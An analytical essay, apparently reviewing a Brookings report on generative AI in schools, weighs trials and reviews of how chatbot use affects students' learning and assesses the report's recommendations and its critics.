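The percentages are relative to low starting scores. A student who would have scored 32.1 out of 100 on the exam after practising from books would score 26.7 after practising with GPT Base. That loss of 5.4 marks is about 17% of 32.1. It doesn't mean that students lost 17 marks or 17% of their mathematical ability.

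The estimate is also fairly rough, with a standard error of 2.2 marks and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1 mark to a loss of about 10. The 1% drop for GPT Tutor is well within what chance would produce. The GPT Tutor students seem to have learned about as much as the classes with books, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. They had laptops too, so laptops alone can't explain why the GPT Base classes did worse.

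Bad advice might have been the cause. When Bastani and colleagues put the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", to GPT Base ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly on a practice problem, the researchers found no sign that students did worse on the matching exam problem. During practice, arithmetic slips also hurt students' scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although high school students should find slips easier to spot. Many students were probably copying answers without following them. (There was a faint sign that the arithmetic slips carried over into the exam, so bad advice may have played a small part.)

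The students' messages support this explanation. In each of the four sessions, only a small fraction of students with GPT Base neither asked for an answer nor simply pasted in the question. Chatbots have become much better at mathematics since 2023. That would help if wrong answers had caused the harm, but if copying caused it, more accurate answers would only give students more reason to copy.

Students didn't notice the effect. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, though they hadn't. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which students say AI helps them understand their work, such as Common Sense Media's.

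The trial bears out one prediction of the dependence loop, that students who rely on AI will do worse on unaided tests even if their coursework looks better. However, the exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students learned from one lesson. Those who used AI learned less than their schoolmates, but they didn't lose an ability they already had, and another hour of practice might have closed the gap. The school was also not typical, since about three quarters of the students had two parents with degrees.

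### Essay writing with four kinds of help

In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder result from a laboratory trial, in which 117 university students did a writing task in a second language. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the students were randomly assigned help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist tool, or no help.

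The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most of the four groups. But they didn't gain significantly more knowledge of the subject than the others, and they were no better at applying what they had learned to something new. They were no more motivated either.

The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced anyone's knowledge, and it was too small to rule that out. If the groups were about equal, each had around 29 students. With groups that size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The loss in Turkey was about 0.2 standard deviations, so Fan and colleagues would probably have missed a similar one.

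"Metacognitive laziness" is their name for relying on AI to do the planning and checking that learners would otherwise do. For instance, a student who asks ChatGPT what is wrong with a draft doesn't have to reread it and decide. In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Carrigan (2026) is sceptical of the experiment's design but thinks the concept is useful. Downes, an education blogger, dismisses the paper and calls such concerns "vague and unmeasurable". That criticism doesn't fit the results on knowledge, which researchers can test. It applies better to the word "laziness", because a student who skips a step may be lazy or may have sensibly decided it wasn't needed.

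### A surprise test after 45 days

Neither trial shows how much students remember weeks later. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates in Brazil to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional means. The students prepared a presentation, and 45 days later he gave them a surprise test. ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch* gives the average scores as 5.75 out of 10 for the ChatGPT group and 6.85 for the others.

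The delay makes this gap more worrying than one that appears minutes after a lesson. However, a November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues lists 85 students for the trial. If the other 35 missed the test, the remaining groups may no longer have been alike, since students who turn up on a given day may differ from those who don't.

The ChatGPT group also reported preparing for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less simply because they studied for 45% less time. This makes little difference to a teacher whose students stop working as soon as an assignment is done, because ChatGPT would still be the reason they learned less. But students who spent the saved time studying might not fall behind.

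### A trial with equal study time

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compared students who spent about the same amount of time studying with and without AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. In half the laboratory sessions, students could use AI and were given a ChatGPT account. In the others, they could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Both groups used nearly all the time allowed.

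Students allowed to use AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, by 7.2 percentage points over an average of 56.3%. On a longer, unannounced test a week later, they were ahead by 3.9 points over an average of 50%, which is less than half a question on a ten-question test. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is suggestive at best.

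The immediate gain is also less certain than it looks, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. Even with the smaller gain, the trial does not support the idea that access to an ordinary chatbot always makes people learn less.

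The students at Middlebury may have done better than those in Turkey because they used AI differently. According to ChatGPT's records, 56% of the students allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts, while 29% had it draft text. Access to AI also shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching. Their essays were no more alike than those of the students without AI, unlike the AI-assisted admissions essays that Moon and colleagues studied. This may be because so many of the Middlebury students wanted explanations more than prose.

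Contractor and Reyes divided the students who used ChatGPT by what they did with it. Those who only had it do the work wrote essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the essays of students without AI. A week later, writing without AI, they scored slightly below that comparison group. The students who only had ChatGPT do the work made up 9% of its users, or about half a dozen people. They had also chosen how to use it, so, as in a survey, the results may reflect differences between the students rather than the effect of how they used ChatGPT.

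Other experiments make the explanation more credible. Contractor and Reyes found six that randomly steered some learners towards using AI to support their own work, and later test scores rose in four. But the trials also differed in who took part. The Middlebury students were adults with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600, so they may have been unusually good at learning from an explanation.

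Students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the estimated gain. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3 points, which was close to the estimate.

In three randomised trials published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading while they had it, but that they did worse afterwards than people who had worked without it. Nachez reports in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* that once the AI was gone, people who had used it had a success rate of 57%, compared with 73% for those who had not, and were nearly twice as likely to give up.

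Giving up matters because the dependence loop relies on students returning to the chatbot, and those who lose patience sooner have a reason to return. The effect seems to depend partly on what people ask for. Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked the AI for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers, although those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn in the first place.

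### The meta-analysis that found large benefits

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a far more favourable result from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. The meta-analysis covered 51 studies published between November 2022 and February 2025, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. Wang and Fan concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance (g = 0.867) and recommended using it broadly across grade levels.

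The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.867 means that the average student with ChatGPT would score higher than about 81% of students without it. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education that found a median effect of 0.10, and another review that put the effect of structured human tutoring at 0.29. The ChatGPT effect is about three times the tutoring effect, which would be extraordinary if it reflected how well the chatbot taught.

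One way to get such a figure is to count scores that students earned with AI at hand. The Turkish trial shows how much this can matter. Dividing its effects by the standard deviation of the classes with books gives these results:

| Chatbot | Effect on practice scores | Effect on unaided exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | +1.26 | −0.01 |

A meta-analysis using this trial's practice scores would record two benefits, one of them very large, whereas the exam scores would give one harm and one effect close to zero. Oregon State University's *AI in education* describes a review that warned that some of the studies it covered had let participants use ChatGPT during the final assessment. Combining many such studies in a meta-analysis still can't show what students learned.

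It is unclear how much this problem contributed to the 0.867, because the meta-analysis had more basic faults. A critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, alleged inconsistent reporting and many errors in copying data from the original studies, and urged the journal to consider a retraction after two weeks of correspondence had resolved nothing.

The journal, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the article on 22 April 2026, three months after the Brookings report came out. Its *Retraction Note* (2026) cites discrepancies in the analysis and credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with first raising them. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal about the retraction. The 404 Media headline is a little misleading because, as GovTech makes clear, the article appeared in another Nature Portfolio journal, not in *Nature* itself.

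The retraction removes a piece of evidence for large benefits without adding any evidence of harm. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a more believable average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. With a benefit of that size, the average student with AI would score higher than about 58% of students without it. This is evidence against the view that AI always harms learning. But many experiments in this field test tools with restrictions or special teaching features, so the average is of little use for predicting how a child would do alone with an ordinary chatbot.

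### The Stanford review and the trials in schools

The review by Walker and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to separate strong studies from weak ones. It draws on a collection of research on AI in education that held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Only 52 met the review's standard for testing cause and effect. Of these, 20 came from an earlier review in March and 32 were new. Most of the 52 are randomised trials. The rest are quasi-experiments, in which researchers choose a comparison group carefully instead of forming one at random.

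An AI model did some of the screening for the new papers, so the reviewers may have missed good studies. A study could also meet the standard without being large or conclusive. The 52 include the MIT essay experiment, whose problems Stanković and colleagues describe at length, and a programming trial with 24 students.

Walker and colleagues conclude that students seem to learn more when AI explains unfamiliar material to them than when it does their assignments, although neither use helps reliably. They add that how students use AI is only one possible explanation for the conflicting results, because the studies also differ in their tools, tasks and students. The March review, Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, had already found that gains can weaken or disappear when students lose access to AI. Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom* notes that the OECD, an organisation of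 mostly wealthy countries, reached much the same conclusion in 2026.

Most of the new studies are of university students. Five of those about students' own use of AI took place in American schools, compared with none in the March review. The largest recent trials with schoolchildren, as Walker and colleagues summarise them, include these:

| Students | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
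| 6,997 in grades 6–8, United States | Mathematics practice software with and without an AI tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of mathematics with Google's Gemini in half the lessons, or ordinary teaching | Gain of 0.26 standard deviations |
| 770 in high school, Taiwan | An AI tutor that adapted the order of exercises, or the same tutor with a fixed order | Gain of 0.15 standard deviations on an unaided exam |
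| 344 aged 14–15, England | Studying texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both | Least learning with the chatbot alone |

The American trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, is the largest of the four. Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but their later results were neither better nor clearly worse. The tutor helped with one practised item when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. In this trial, AI seems to have taken up students' time without replacing much of their thinking, which is a different problem from the one in the Brookings report.

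The gain in Sierra Leone is impressive for eight weeks, and it is evidence against the claim that classroom AI must weaken learning. But the trial tested a whole way of teaching. Teachers set the objectives, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work afterwards, so Gemini may account for only part of the gain. Google, which makes Gemini, was also one of the organisations behind the trial. In Taiwan, both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial can't show whether students would have learned more or less without one.

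The English trial, by Kreijkes and colleagues, comes closest to the Brookings warning. Students who took notes understood and remembered the texts better than those who only used a chatbot, whether or not the note-takers also had the chatbot. Yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Note-taking is a demanding way to study, so the chatbot might have done better if compared with rereading the text.

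Three of these four trials tested narrow use, but the main concern in the Brookings report is wide use, such as unsupervised homework with ChatGPT. Such use is hard to randomise, because researchers can't easily keep a control group of children away from chatbots at home.

Two studies from 2026 look at conditions closer to homework, but they did not randomise who used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian and colleagues, analyses millions of answers from an online mathematics platform that American students use from grade 5 to college. It compares text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that depend on a graph. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems.

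In supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly also fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, a fall of that size would leave about 64%. A general decline in reading could also have made text problems harder, but it wouldn't explain why students began finishing them faster. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian's fear that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything", but the study covered only mathematics problems and can't show whether that is so.

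The other study, by Strömberg and colleagues, followed secondary school students in China. Contractor and Reyes report that students who used AI did worse in exams, but that the lower scores were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same. The fastest finishers may have cared less about learning to begin with, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI does most harm when it replaces students' own work.

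## When AI supports thinking, and what the report recommends

The Brookings recommendations are based on the idea that if AI does most harm when it replaces students' own work, it should do less harm, and perhaps some good, when students still have to do that work themselves. In their slides, Burns and colleagues write that the benefits of AI "appear to accrue" from narrow use and the risks from wide use.

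### Narrow and wide use

Narrow use of AI has a set purpose and a teacher's guidance, while wide use is unsupervised. In her Brookings commentary on cognitive stunting, Winthrop called the chatbots and companions that children use this second way "give-me-the-answer machines".

Suppose a 12-year-old has to work out the original price of a coat that costs £24 after a 20% discount. A general chatbot will probably divide 24 by 0.8, give the answer, £30, and explain the method. The student can copy the answer without reading the explanation.

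A tool can wait for the student to type an attempt before it helps. Suppose the problem is to find the original price of an item that costs £24 after a 20% discount. A common mistake is to add 20% to £24, which gives £28.80. The tool could then ask the student to take 20% off £28.80. The result is £23.04, not £24, so the student discovers that the method doesn't work and may realise that £24 is 80% of the original price.

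A student who gets to £30 this way has tried a method, tested it and corrected it. But the tool can't guarantee that students will do this, because a student in a hurry can type a random number or ask another chatbot. A keen student can also get this kind of help from a general chatbot by showing it the £28.80 and asking what went wrong.

The distinction between narrow and wide use combines the type of tool, the quality of its content, the teacher's role and what the student does, which don't always go together. The Middlebury students in Contractor and Reyes' trial used ordinary ChatGPT without a teacher's guidance, but many asked it for explanations, and on average they learned at least as much as students without AI. But a classroom tool can leave students with little to think about. In some school studies, AI marked students' work, teachers checked the AI's comments, and students rewrote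 only the parts it had flagged. For offloading, the most important factor is whether the student does the thinking that the task is supposed to teach. Narrow use makes this more likely because a teacher has planned the task.

### The review of 84 studies

To show that narrow use can help, Winthrop cites a review of 84 empirical studies without naming it. The number and subject match *A Systematic Review of Generative AI in K–12* (2025), by researchers at Hunan University in China. They looked for studies in which learners aged 3 to 18 had used generative AI at school or at home, and found 817 records in two databases. They kept 84 studies that scored at least 3 on a quality checklist covering quantitative, qualitative and mixed research. (The published counts don't quite add up. Excluding 470 of 605 records should have left 135 to read in full, but the researchers report 119.)

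The checklist judges whether researchers carried out a study well for its type. A careful interview study can pass, even though it can't show that AI caused anyone to learn more. The Hunan researchers also didn't require a comparison group or an unaided test. Walker and colleagues set a much stricter standard in their Stanford review.

The studies most often reported effects on students' feelings and sense of themselves, such as motivation and confidence, less often on their skills, and least often on their knowledge and reasoning. Some of the improvements in skills were in the grammar and coherence of writing students had produced with AI, which may show the AI's ability more than the student's.

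Still, the review fits the idea of narrow use fairly well. Gains in understanding were most common when teachers supervised, tasks were realistic and students had structured support. Several studies asked students to find mistakes or made-up information in the AI's output, so they had to keep working after the chatbot answered. The Hunan researchers also warn of an "illusion of participation", in which students seem to complete a task but use AI to generate the answers and never acquire the skill. Winthrop wrote only that AI "can be integrated as a support to student learning", and the review is good enough evidence for that, though it can't show how often AI helps or by how much.

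### AI that advises the tutor

Another way to prevent offloading is to give the AI to the adult instead of the student. *About AI and Kids* (2026), a blog's copy of an article by the Center for Humane Technology, lists Stanford's Tutor CoPilot as one of the Brookings report's success stories. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor during an online lesson. According to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, the tutor sees three suggestions and can choose one, edit it or ask for new ones.

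Between March and May 2024, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 elementary school students to text-chat sessions with tutors who either worked alone or had an AI tool called Tutor CoPilot. Students whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain reached 9 points among students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors, so the tool narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger tutors. It cost about $20 per tutor a year.

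Tutors with the AI were also 10 points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, according to Stanford SCALE. This is nearly the opposite of offloading, because the AI helped tutors get students to think more. But the trial can't show that students can safely use chatbots themselves, since the children dealt only with their tutors.

The Center for Humane Technology article also describes a World Bank trial in Nigeria, in which AI tutoring improved first-year secondary students' English by 0.23 standard deviations in six weeks. The article calls this the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. That implies an ordinary year of school raises scores by only about 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects students' slow normal progress as much as the effect of the AI. The researchers attributed the success to AI that complemented teachers instead of replacing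 them.

But AI for teachers doesn't always help students. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye by Sungu and colleagues, who gave secondary school teachers a general AI tool for their work. Students' motivation fell, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Test scores didn't change significantly overall, but they fell among students of teachers who performed below the median. Teachers mainly used the tool to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision.

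Sungu and colleagues think these teachers were delegating part of their teaching to AI, much as a student delegates an essay, though the trial doesn't establish that this caused the harm. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot has to choose a reply while a child waits, whereas a teacher can print a worksheet without reading it closely. AI tools for adults may therefore also need to keep their users thinking.

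### Less credit for finished tasks

Burns and colleagues make 12 recommendations and, on their web page, urge everyone concerned to advance at least one over the next three years. Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026), a brief published in March, lists who should lead each one and who should support it. This partly answers Penuel's (2026) complaint in *NEPC Review* that the report doesn't make clear who should carry out the recommendations.

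The first recommendation is to move schools away from "transactional task completion". This would weaken the reward in the dependence loop, because a chatbot can't get a student a good grade for something the student has to do in person. For example, Brookings suggests debates in which students switch sides halfway through. A student might prepare with a chatbot, but would still have to understand both sides to argue them in class. Brookings also suggests tasks that students must plan, monitor and adapt, and projects connected to their own interests.

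The brief supports these ideas with general research on learning, such as findings that students learn better when they feel they belong and can apply what they learn. It also cites educational thinkers such as John Dewey, who wrote long before generative AI. These sources are a reasonable basis for changing schools, but they don't test whether the change would reduce offloading. In Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial, marks for practice gave students a reason to copy from the chatbot. Researchers could repeat the trial without those marks in half the classes. If students in those classes copied less and did better on the exam, that would be much stronger evidence for this recommendation.

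### Which tasks students can hand over

Brookings also wants teachers to decide which parts of their lessons should use AI and which should be "AI-resistant". The brief gives drafting, generating ideas and revising as examples of tasks where AI can support learning. Its examples of what to protect are discussion with other people, ethical judgement and developing a student's own voice.

These examples are hard to reconcile with the report's warning, because the 13-year-old writing about the slave trade did much of the thinking while drafting and revising. Brookings seems to mean feedback and demonstrations of writing techniques, which leave the writing to the student. But a school that simply told students they could use AI for drafting might cause the offloading that Burns and colleagues want to prevent.

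Lodge and Loble offer a clearer rule, which is that the work a student can hand to AI depends on what the lesson is meant to teach. A student writing a history essay can hand over the grammar but not the reasoning, which builds the "thinking infrastructure" students need to keep learning.

The two approaches would act on different parts of the dependence loop. Changing what schools reward gives students less reason to offload anything, while Lodge and Loble's rule allows some offloading and is meant to keep it from spreading. The rule depends on students stopping where the teacher tells them to. If the loop works as Burns and colleagues describe, a student who saves 10 minutes on grammar will be tempted to save another 40 on the argument. The same chatbot can do both, so the rule probably works best in class or with a tool that only checks grammar.

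### Tools that "teach, not tell"

Another recommendation aims at the start of the loop, when a student hands over the work. Brookings wants companies to build AI tools that "teach, not tell", and the brief describes four designs:

| Design | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| "Antagonistic" AI | Challenges and criticises the student's ideas instead of agreeing with them |
| Progressive disclosure | Gives a little information at a time and more when the student asks or progresses |
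| Explainable AI | Shows how it reached its answer |
| Cognitive forcing | Makes the student stop and think before it helps |

The example of cognitive forcing is a writing tutor that asks students to name three things to improve in their essay before it comments, which leaves some of the thinking to them. In the example of explainable AI, a tool asked for 15 + 27 explains that 15 + 20 = 35 and 35 + 7 = 42. A student can learn the method from this explanation, but the tool has still done the whole sum, as the general chatbot did with the coat.

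The brief offers little evidence for these designs. For cognitive forcing, it cites research on how people make decisions with AI's help, not on how children learn. It says only that antagonistic AI "may prove particularly beneficial" in education. An AI that argues back could stop students from accepting fluent text without checking it, breaking the loop at the point where they think less. But a 13-year-old who knows little about the subject might give in to the chatbot's objections.

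Walker and colleagues summarise more direct tests, most of which came out after the Brookings report:

| Students | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 199 college students, United States | AI that gave the answer and an explanation at once, or encouragement and hints first | Higher test scores with the answer at once |
| University students, Spain | AI access that an adaptive system controlled, unrestricted AI or no AI | Controlled access beat unrestricted AI but not clearly no AI |
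| 241 in grades 7–9, Germany | ChatGPT with or without added prompts about motivation or learning strategies | No clear difference in learning |
| 42 undergraduates, United States | Answering before consulting AI, or unrestricted AI | Those who answered first found the AI less credible |

In two further American studies, researchers made university students attempt a task before using AI, or offered help to those who seemed to be struggling. Neither approach significantly improved learning.

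The result for the 199 college students seems to contradict the Brookings advice, because those who got hints first scored lower, even though they felt more independent and put in more mental effort. But the AI was giving feedback on tasks, so both groups had presumably tried them first. In the coat example, this would be like letting the student type £28.80 and then explaining why the answer is £30. An attempt followed by a clear explanation may teach more than an attempt followed by a long series of hints, especially if the student doesn't know enough to use them.

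The quality of the help may also matter. Walker and colleagues point out that the hints in the Turkish mathematics trial relied on guidance from teachers. The college students got their hints from the AI, which eventually revealed the answers.

In both the Spanish and Turkish trials, students with restricted AI did better than those with unrestricted AI, but no better than those without any. The restrictions may have prevented harm without adding a benefit. That is a weak reason for a school to buy an AI tutor, but a much better reason for a company to add restrictions to a chatbot that millions of children already use for homework.

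### Whether students would choose the study mode

Some chatbots already have a "study mode" that guides students instead of answering straight away. Winthrop doubts that many students will use it. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, she compared offering it beside the ordinary chatbot to putting broccoli next to Oreos and expecting children to choose the broccoli. She thinks technology companies design for motivated students, probably because the designers were motivated students themselves.

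Research on motivation gives her some support. *About AI and Kids* cites a 2024 survey of more than 65,000 American students by Brookings and Transcend, an education organisation. About half of those in middle and high school described learning experiences likely to encourage coasting. Winthrop said that fewer than 4% are regularly in "explorer mode", when they take the initiative and want to learn for its own sake. These figures describe school in general rather than students' choice of chatbot, but they suggest that an optional study mode would mostly attract students who need it least.

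Students may avoid a study mode because the easier option seems to work better, not because they are lazy. Those in Kreijkes and colleagues' English trial thought the chatbot was more helpful than taking notes, and students who believe this can't be expected to choose the harder option for its benefits.

Companies could avoid the problem by making study mode the default for children, or the only option. A company that did this might lose users to a less demanding competitor, though, and Brookings argues that investors often reward companies for the time people spend on their products. The head of one education company told the researchers that AI had nearly halved the time teachers needed to write administrative reports, and that the board had then complained about falling engagement.

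Schools have some power here because they buy so much software. The Center for Humane Technology article suggests that districts agree on common criteria for companies to meet. This could improve the tools schools provide, but students could still use an ordinary chatbot on their own phones.

### AI literacy

Brookings also recommends teaching AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works, what its limits are and how to use it responsibly. Students could teach one another in short sessions how to check AI's answers and when not to use it. China requires at least eight hours of AI education a year from age six. In the dependence loop, AI literacy would help students decide whether to hand over a task and, later, whether to trust the result.

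There is some evidence that skill with AI helps students learn. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Anand and Idan in which 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, studied machine learning for three days with ChatGPT or with other resources. ChatGPT improved scores on average, and students who were better at writing prompts and checking the output gained more. But the researchers didn't assign that skill at random, so those students may have learned more for other reasons. Giving beginners an outline of the concepts and an order to study them in brought a marginal improvement.

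AI literacy is less likely to help students who already know the risks, because understanding how a chatbot works doesn't reduce the work an assignment takes. The college students on Fitzpatrick's blog, for example, knew the risks and still struggled not to use AI.

The brief suggests that students keep a record of when AI helps them struggle productively and when it leads them to offload their thinking. This could show teachers which assignments most tempt students to offload. It would be a poor way to measure learning, because students in the Turkish trial didn't notice that they had learned less. A teacher could make the record more useful by comparing it with a short test taken without AI.

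### Research on children's development

Brookings also wants more research, including studies that follow children over several years. This could show whether the loop exists and which of the other recommendations would break it. The brief urges researchers to publish early findings quickly, because good evidence about social media and children arrived only after companies had built their businesses around keeping users engaged and regulation had become harder.

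A member of the expert panel went further and proposed that governments consider treating general-purpose chatbots and AI companions somewhat like medicines. Researchers would run a series of trials, and companies would have to list any proven harms to learning on a label. Governments could restrict access for some age groups if problems emerged later.

The comparison is hard to apply in practice because a medicine usually stays the same after its trials, while a company can change a chatbot in a week. A trial long enough to detect stunting could take years, and by then nobody would be using the version the researchers had tested. Shorter trials with unaided tests would be more practical, and researchers could repeat them whenever a company made a major change.

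### Rules and bans in schools

Brookings praises 2024 guidance from Washington state, under which good use of AI begins with a person's own question and ends with that person's reflection and edits. This excludes pure copying, but a student who types in an essay question, gets an essay back and changes a few sentences could claim to have followed it. To prevent offloading, the guidance would also need to cover what the student does between the question and the edits.

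Two large American school districts have since taken a stricter approach. Education Week (September 2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, reported that New York City had announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. The announcements came eight months after the Brookings report, but that isn't evidence that the report influenced them.

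Both policies are stricter than the Brookings recommendations, which would still allow narrow uses of AI. A full ban stops students from handing their thinking to AI in class, but it rules out lessons like the successful ones with Gemini in Sierra Leone. New York's distinction by age better fits the argument that younger children are at greater risk, although researchers haven't yet shown at what age the risk falls.

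Neither district can easily control what happens at home, and one student had already told the Brookings researchers how students got around a school's ban on ChatGPT. A ban would do more to break the loop if teachers also stopped giving credit for homework that a chatbot can do.

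## How reviewers judged the report and how the press retold it

In a review released by the National Education Policy Center on 12 March 2026, William Penuel asked how good the evidence for the Brookings warning is and whether schools will manage to act on it. The centre, at the University of Colorado Boulder, publishes expert reviews of think tank reports. Penuel is a professor at the university who studies how organisations carry out education policies, and he directed evaluation research at a centre for technology in learning for 13 years.

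Penuel thinks the range of people and research behind the report makes it useful for anticipating how AI might help or harm students. But he finds that Burns and colleagues don't weigh their evidence by quality or type, and that they give decision makers little help in choosing between their 12 recommendations or carrying them out. He also criticises their reluctance to judge whether AI's future benefits could outweigh its present risks.

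Another review from the same centre was harsher, and the two are easy to confuse. In it, Bradley Robinson examined a different report, on measuring AI in education, by the American education organisation Bellwether. He thought that report was more promotional than critical, according to the National Education Policy Center.

### Strong and weak evidence side by side

Penuel thinks readers could draw very different conclusions from evidence that nobody has weighed for them. This could happen with the recommendations brief that Brookings published in March, in which Burns and colleagues support some of their advice with published research and some with the words "Delphi panelist" in brackets. In the passage on teaching writing, they cite research for the importance of motivation and feedback, then rely on a panellist for the claim that choosing tasks carefully lets AI open up new educational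 possibilities. A school leader who gave both kinds of support equal weight might be more willing to buy AI writing tools than one who noticed the difference.

Brookings acknowledges that the evidence is limited. In its Chinese summary, it describes rigorous long-term studies of AI's effects on students as scarce and expects new technology to make parts of the report out of date. Piedmont Exedra quotes Brookings as writing that "not even AI's creators" can predict its dangers or benefits with complete accuracy. In a companion commentary, Brookings says the report is meant to start a conversation, "not to be the last word".

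These statements are candid, but they address only part of Penuel's criticism. A general warning makes readers a little more careful about everything, but they need to know which claims deserve more trust. Burns and colleagues could have marked each claim as resting on interviews, a survey or a controlled trial. Walker and colleagues later did something like this for research on AI in education by separating the few studies that could test cause and effect from the rest.

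The report and the commentary also aren't always as cautious as these statements suggest. The commentary says that offloading and dependency are "atrophying students' learning", without attributing this to anyone. The English teacher who writes Mutantfrog quotes a similar passage from the report, in which students' ability to learn "is being undermined" by overuse of AI. If good long-term studies are scarce, these claims are more confident than the evidence allows.

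### The study of 3G and test scores

One of the more rigorous studies that Brookings cites is about fast mobile internet, not AI. In *3G Internet and Human Capital Development*, Jain and Stemper (2024) studied what happened to students when 3G reached the places where they lived. They combined data on 3G coverage in 82 countries with scores from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science.

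They used the fact that 3G arrived in different places at different times. Suppose one region gets 3G between two rounds of tests, and its average score falls from 480 to 474. Another region, still without 3G, falls from 470 to 468. The first fell by 6 points and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of 3G is a loss of 4 points. If they had compared heavy internet users with light ones, they would have faced the same problem as Gerlich, because struggling students might spend more time online. Students' own habits are much less of a problem with the 3G comparison, because students don't decide when 3G reaches their region.

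This reasoning assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without 3G. The assumption could fail if phone companies built first in places where schools or jobs were already changing for other reasons.

Jain and Stemper found that 3G led many more teenagers to own smartphones and use the internet, and that it lowered scores in all three subjects by roughly a quarter of a year of learning. They also found that students made friends less easily and had a weaker sense of belonging. In a 2025 version of the paper, they report that the losses were concentrated among lower-achieving students and came from exposure during adolescence. University of Auckland's *Study reveals impact of internet use on student test scores* (2024) reports that scores fell most among girls, students whose parents had less education and those in lower-income countries. Daily browsing also rose most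 in these groups, which makes it more believable that the internet caused the decline.

This is good evidence that a popular technology can harm learning. But Jain and Stemper point to passive time online, less efficient study and weaker social ties as explanations, which are different from handing over one's thinking. A teenager who gives homework to a chatbot can hand it in on time and get a good grade, whereas one who watches videos all evening may not do it at all. The data also end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. Researchers can't easily repeat the method with chatbots, because ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once instead of spreading region by region.

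The study is also an odd choice to support Brookings's argument. The Chinese summary cites it just after saying that education systems that invest heavily in technology don't necessarily get better results, but 3G wasn't an investment in education. Phone companies built the networks for everyone, and teenagers used them as they liked. 3G is therefore closer to wide use of AI than to narrow use, and the study is a poor guide to tools that a teacher has chosen for a lesson.

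Mobile internet can also affect schooling in ways that have little to do with how well students think. Pham and Caldarola (2024), in *3G internet diffusion and secondary education attainment*, found that 3G in Vietnam helped more young people complete lower secondary school but discouraged further study. They think the reason is that 3G brought more jobs and made staying in school less worthwhile. This could complicate studies of test scores, because PISA tests only 15-year-olds enrolled in school. If 3G kept more struggling students in school until that age, the average score could fall even if nobody had learned less.

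### Who is supposed to act

Penuel, reviewing the January report, found little clarity about who should carry out the recommendations. His criticism may have been fair at the time, but the table in the March brief partly addresses it by assigning leading and supporting roles to eight groups: governments, funders, technology companies, education systems, civil society organisations, families, researchers and students. Burns and colleagues note that the roles may differ from country to country.

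However, a named leader still has to decide what to do first. The brief gives all eight groups a role in moving schools away from "transactional task completion", so each group could easily leave the work to the others. It divides this recommendation into five actions, including new teaching methods and real-world projects, but a school with money for only one would still have to work out which would help most. Brookings does want schools to adopt measurable criteria for judging their use of AI, which is close to what Penuel asked for, but these would help only after a school has chosen an action.

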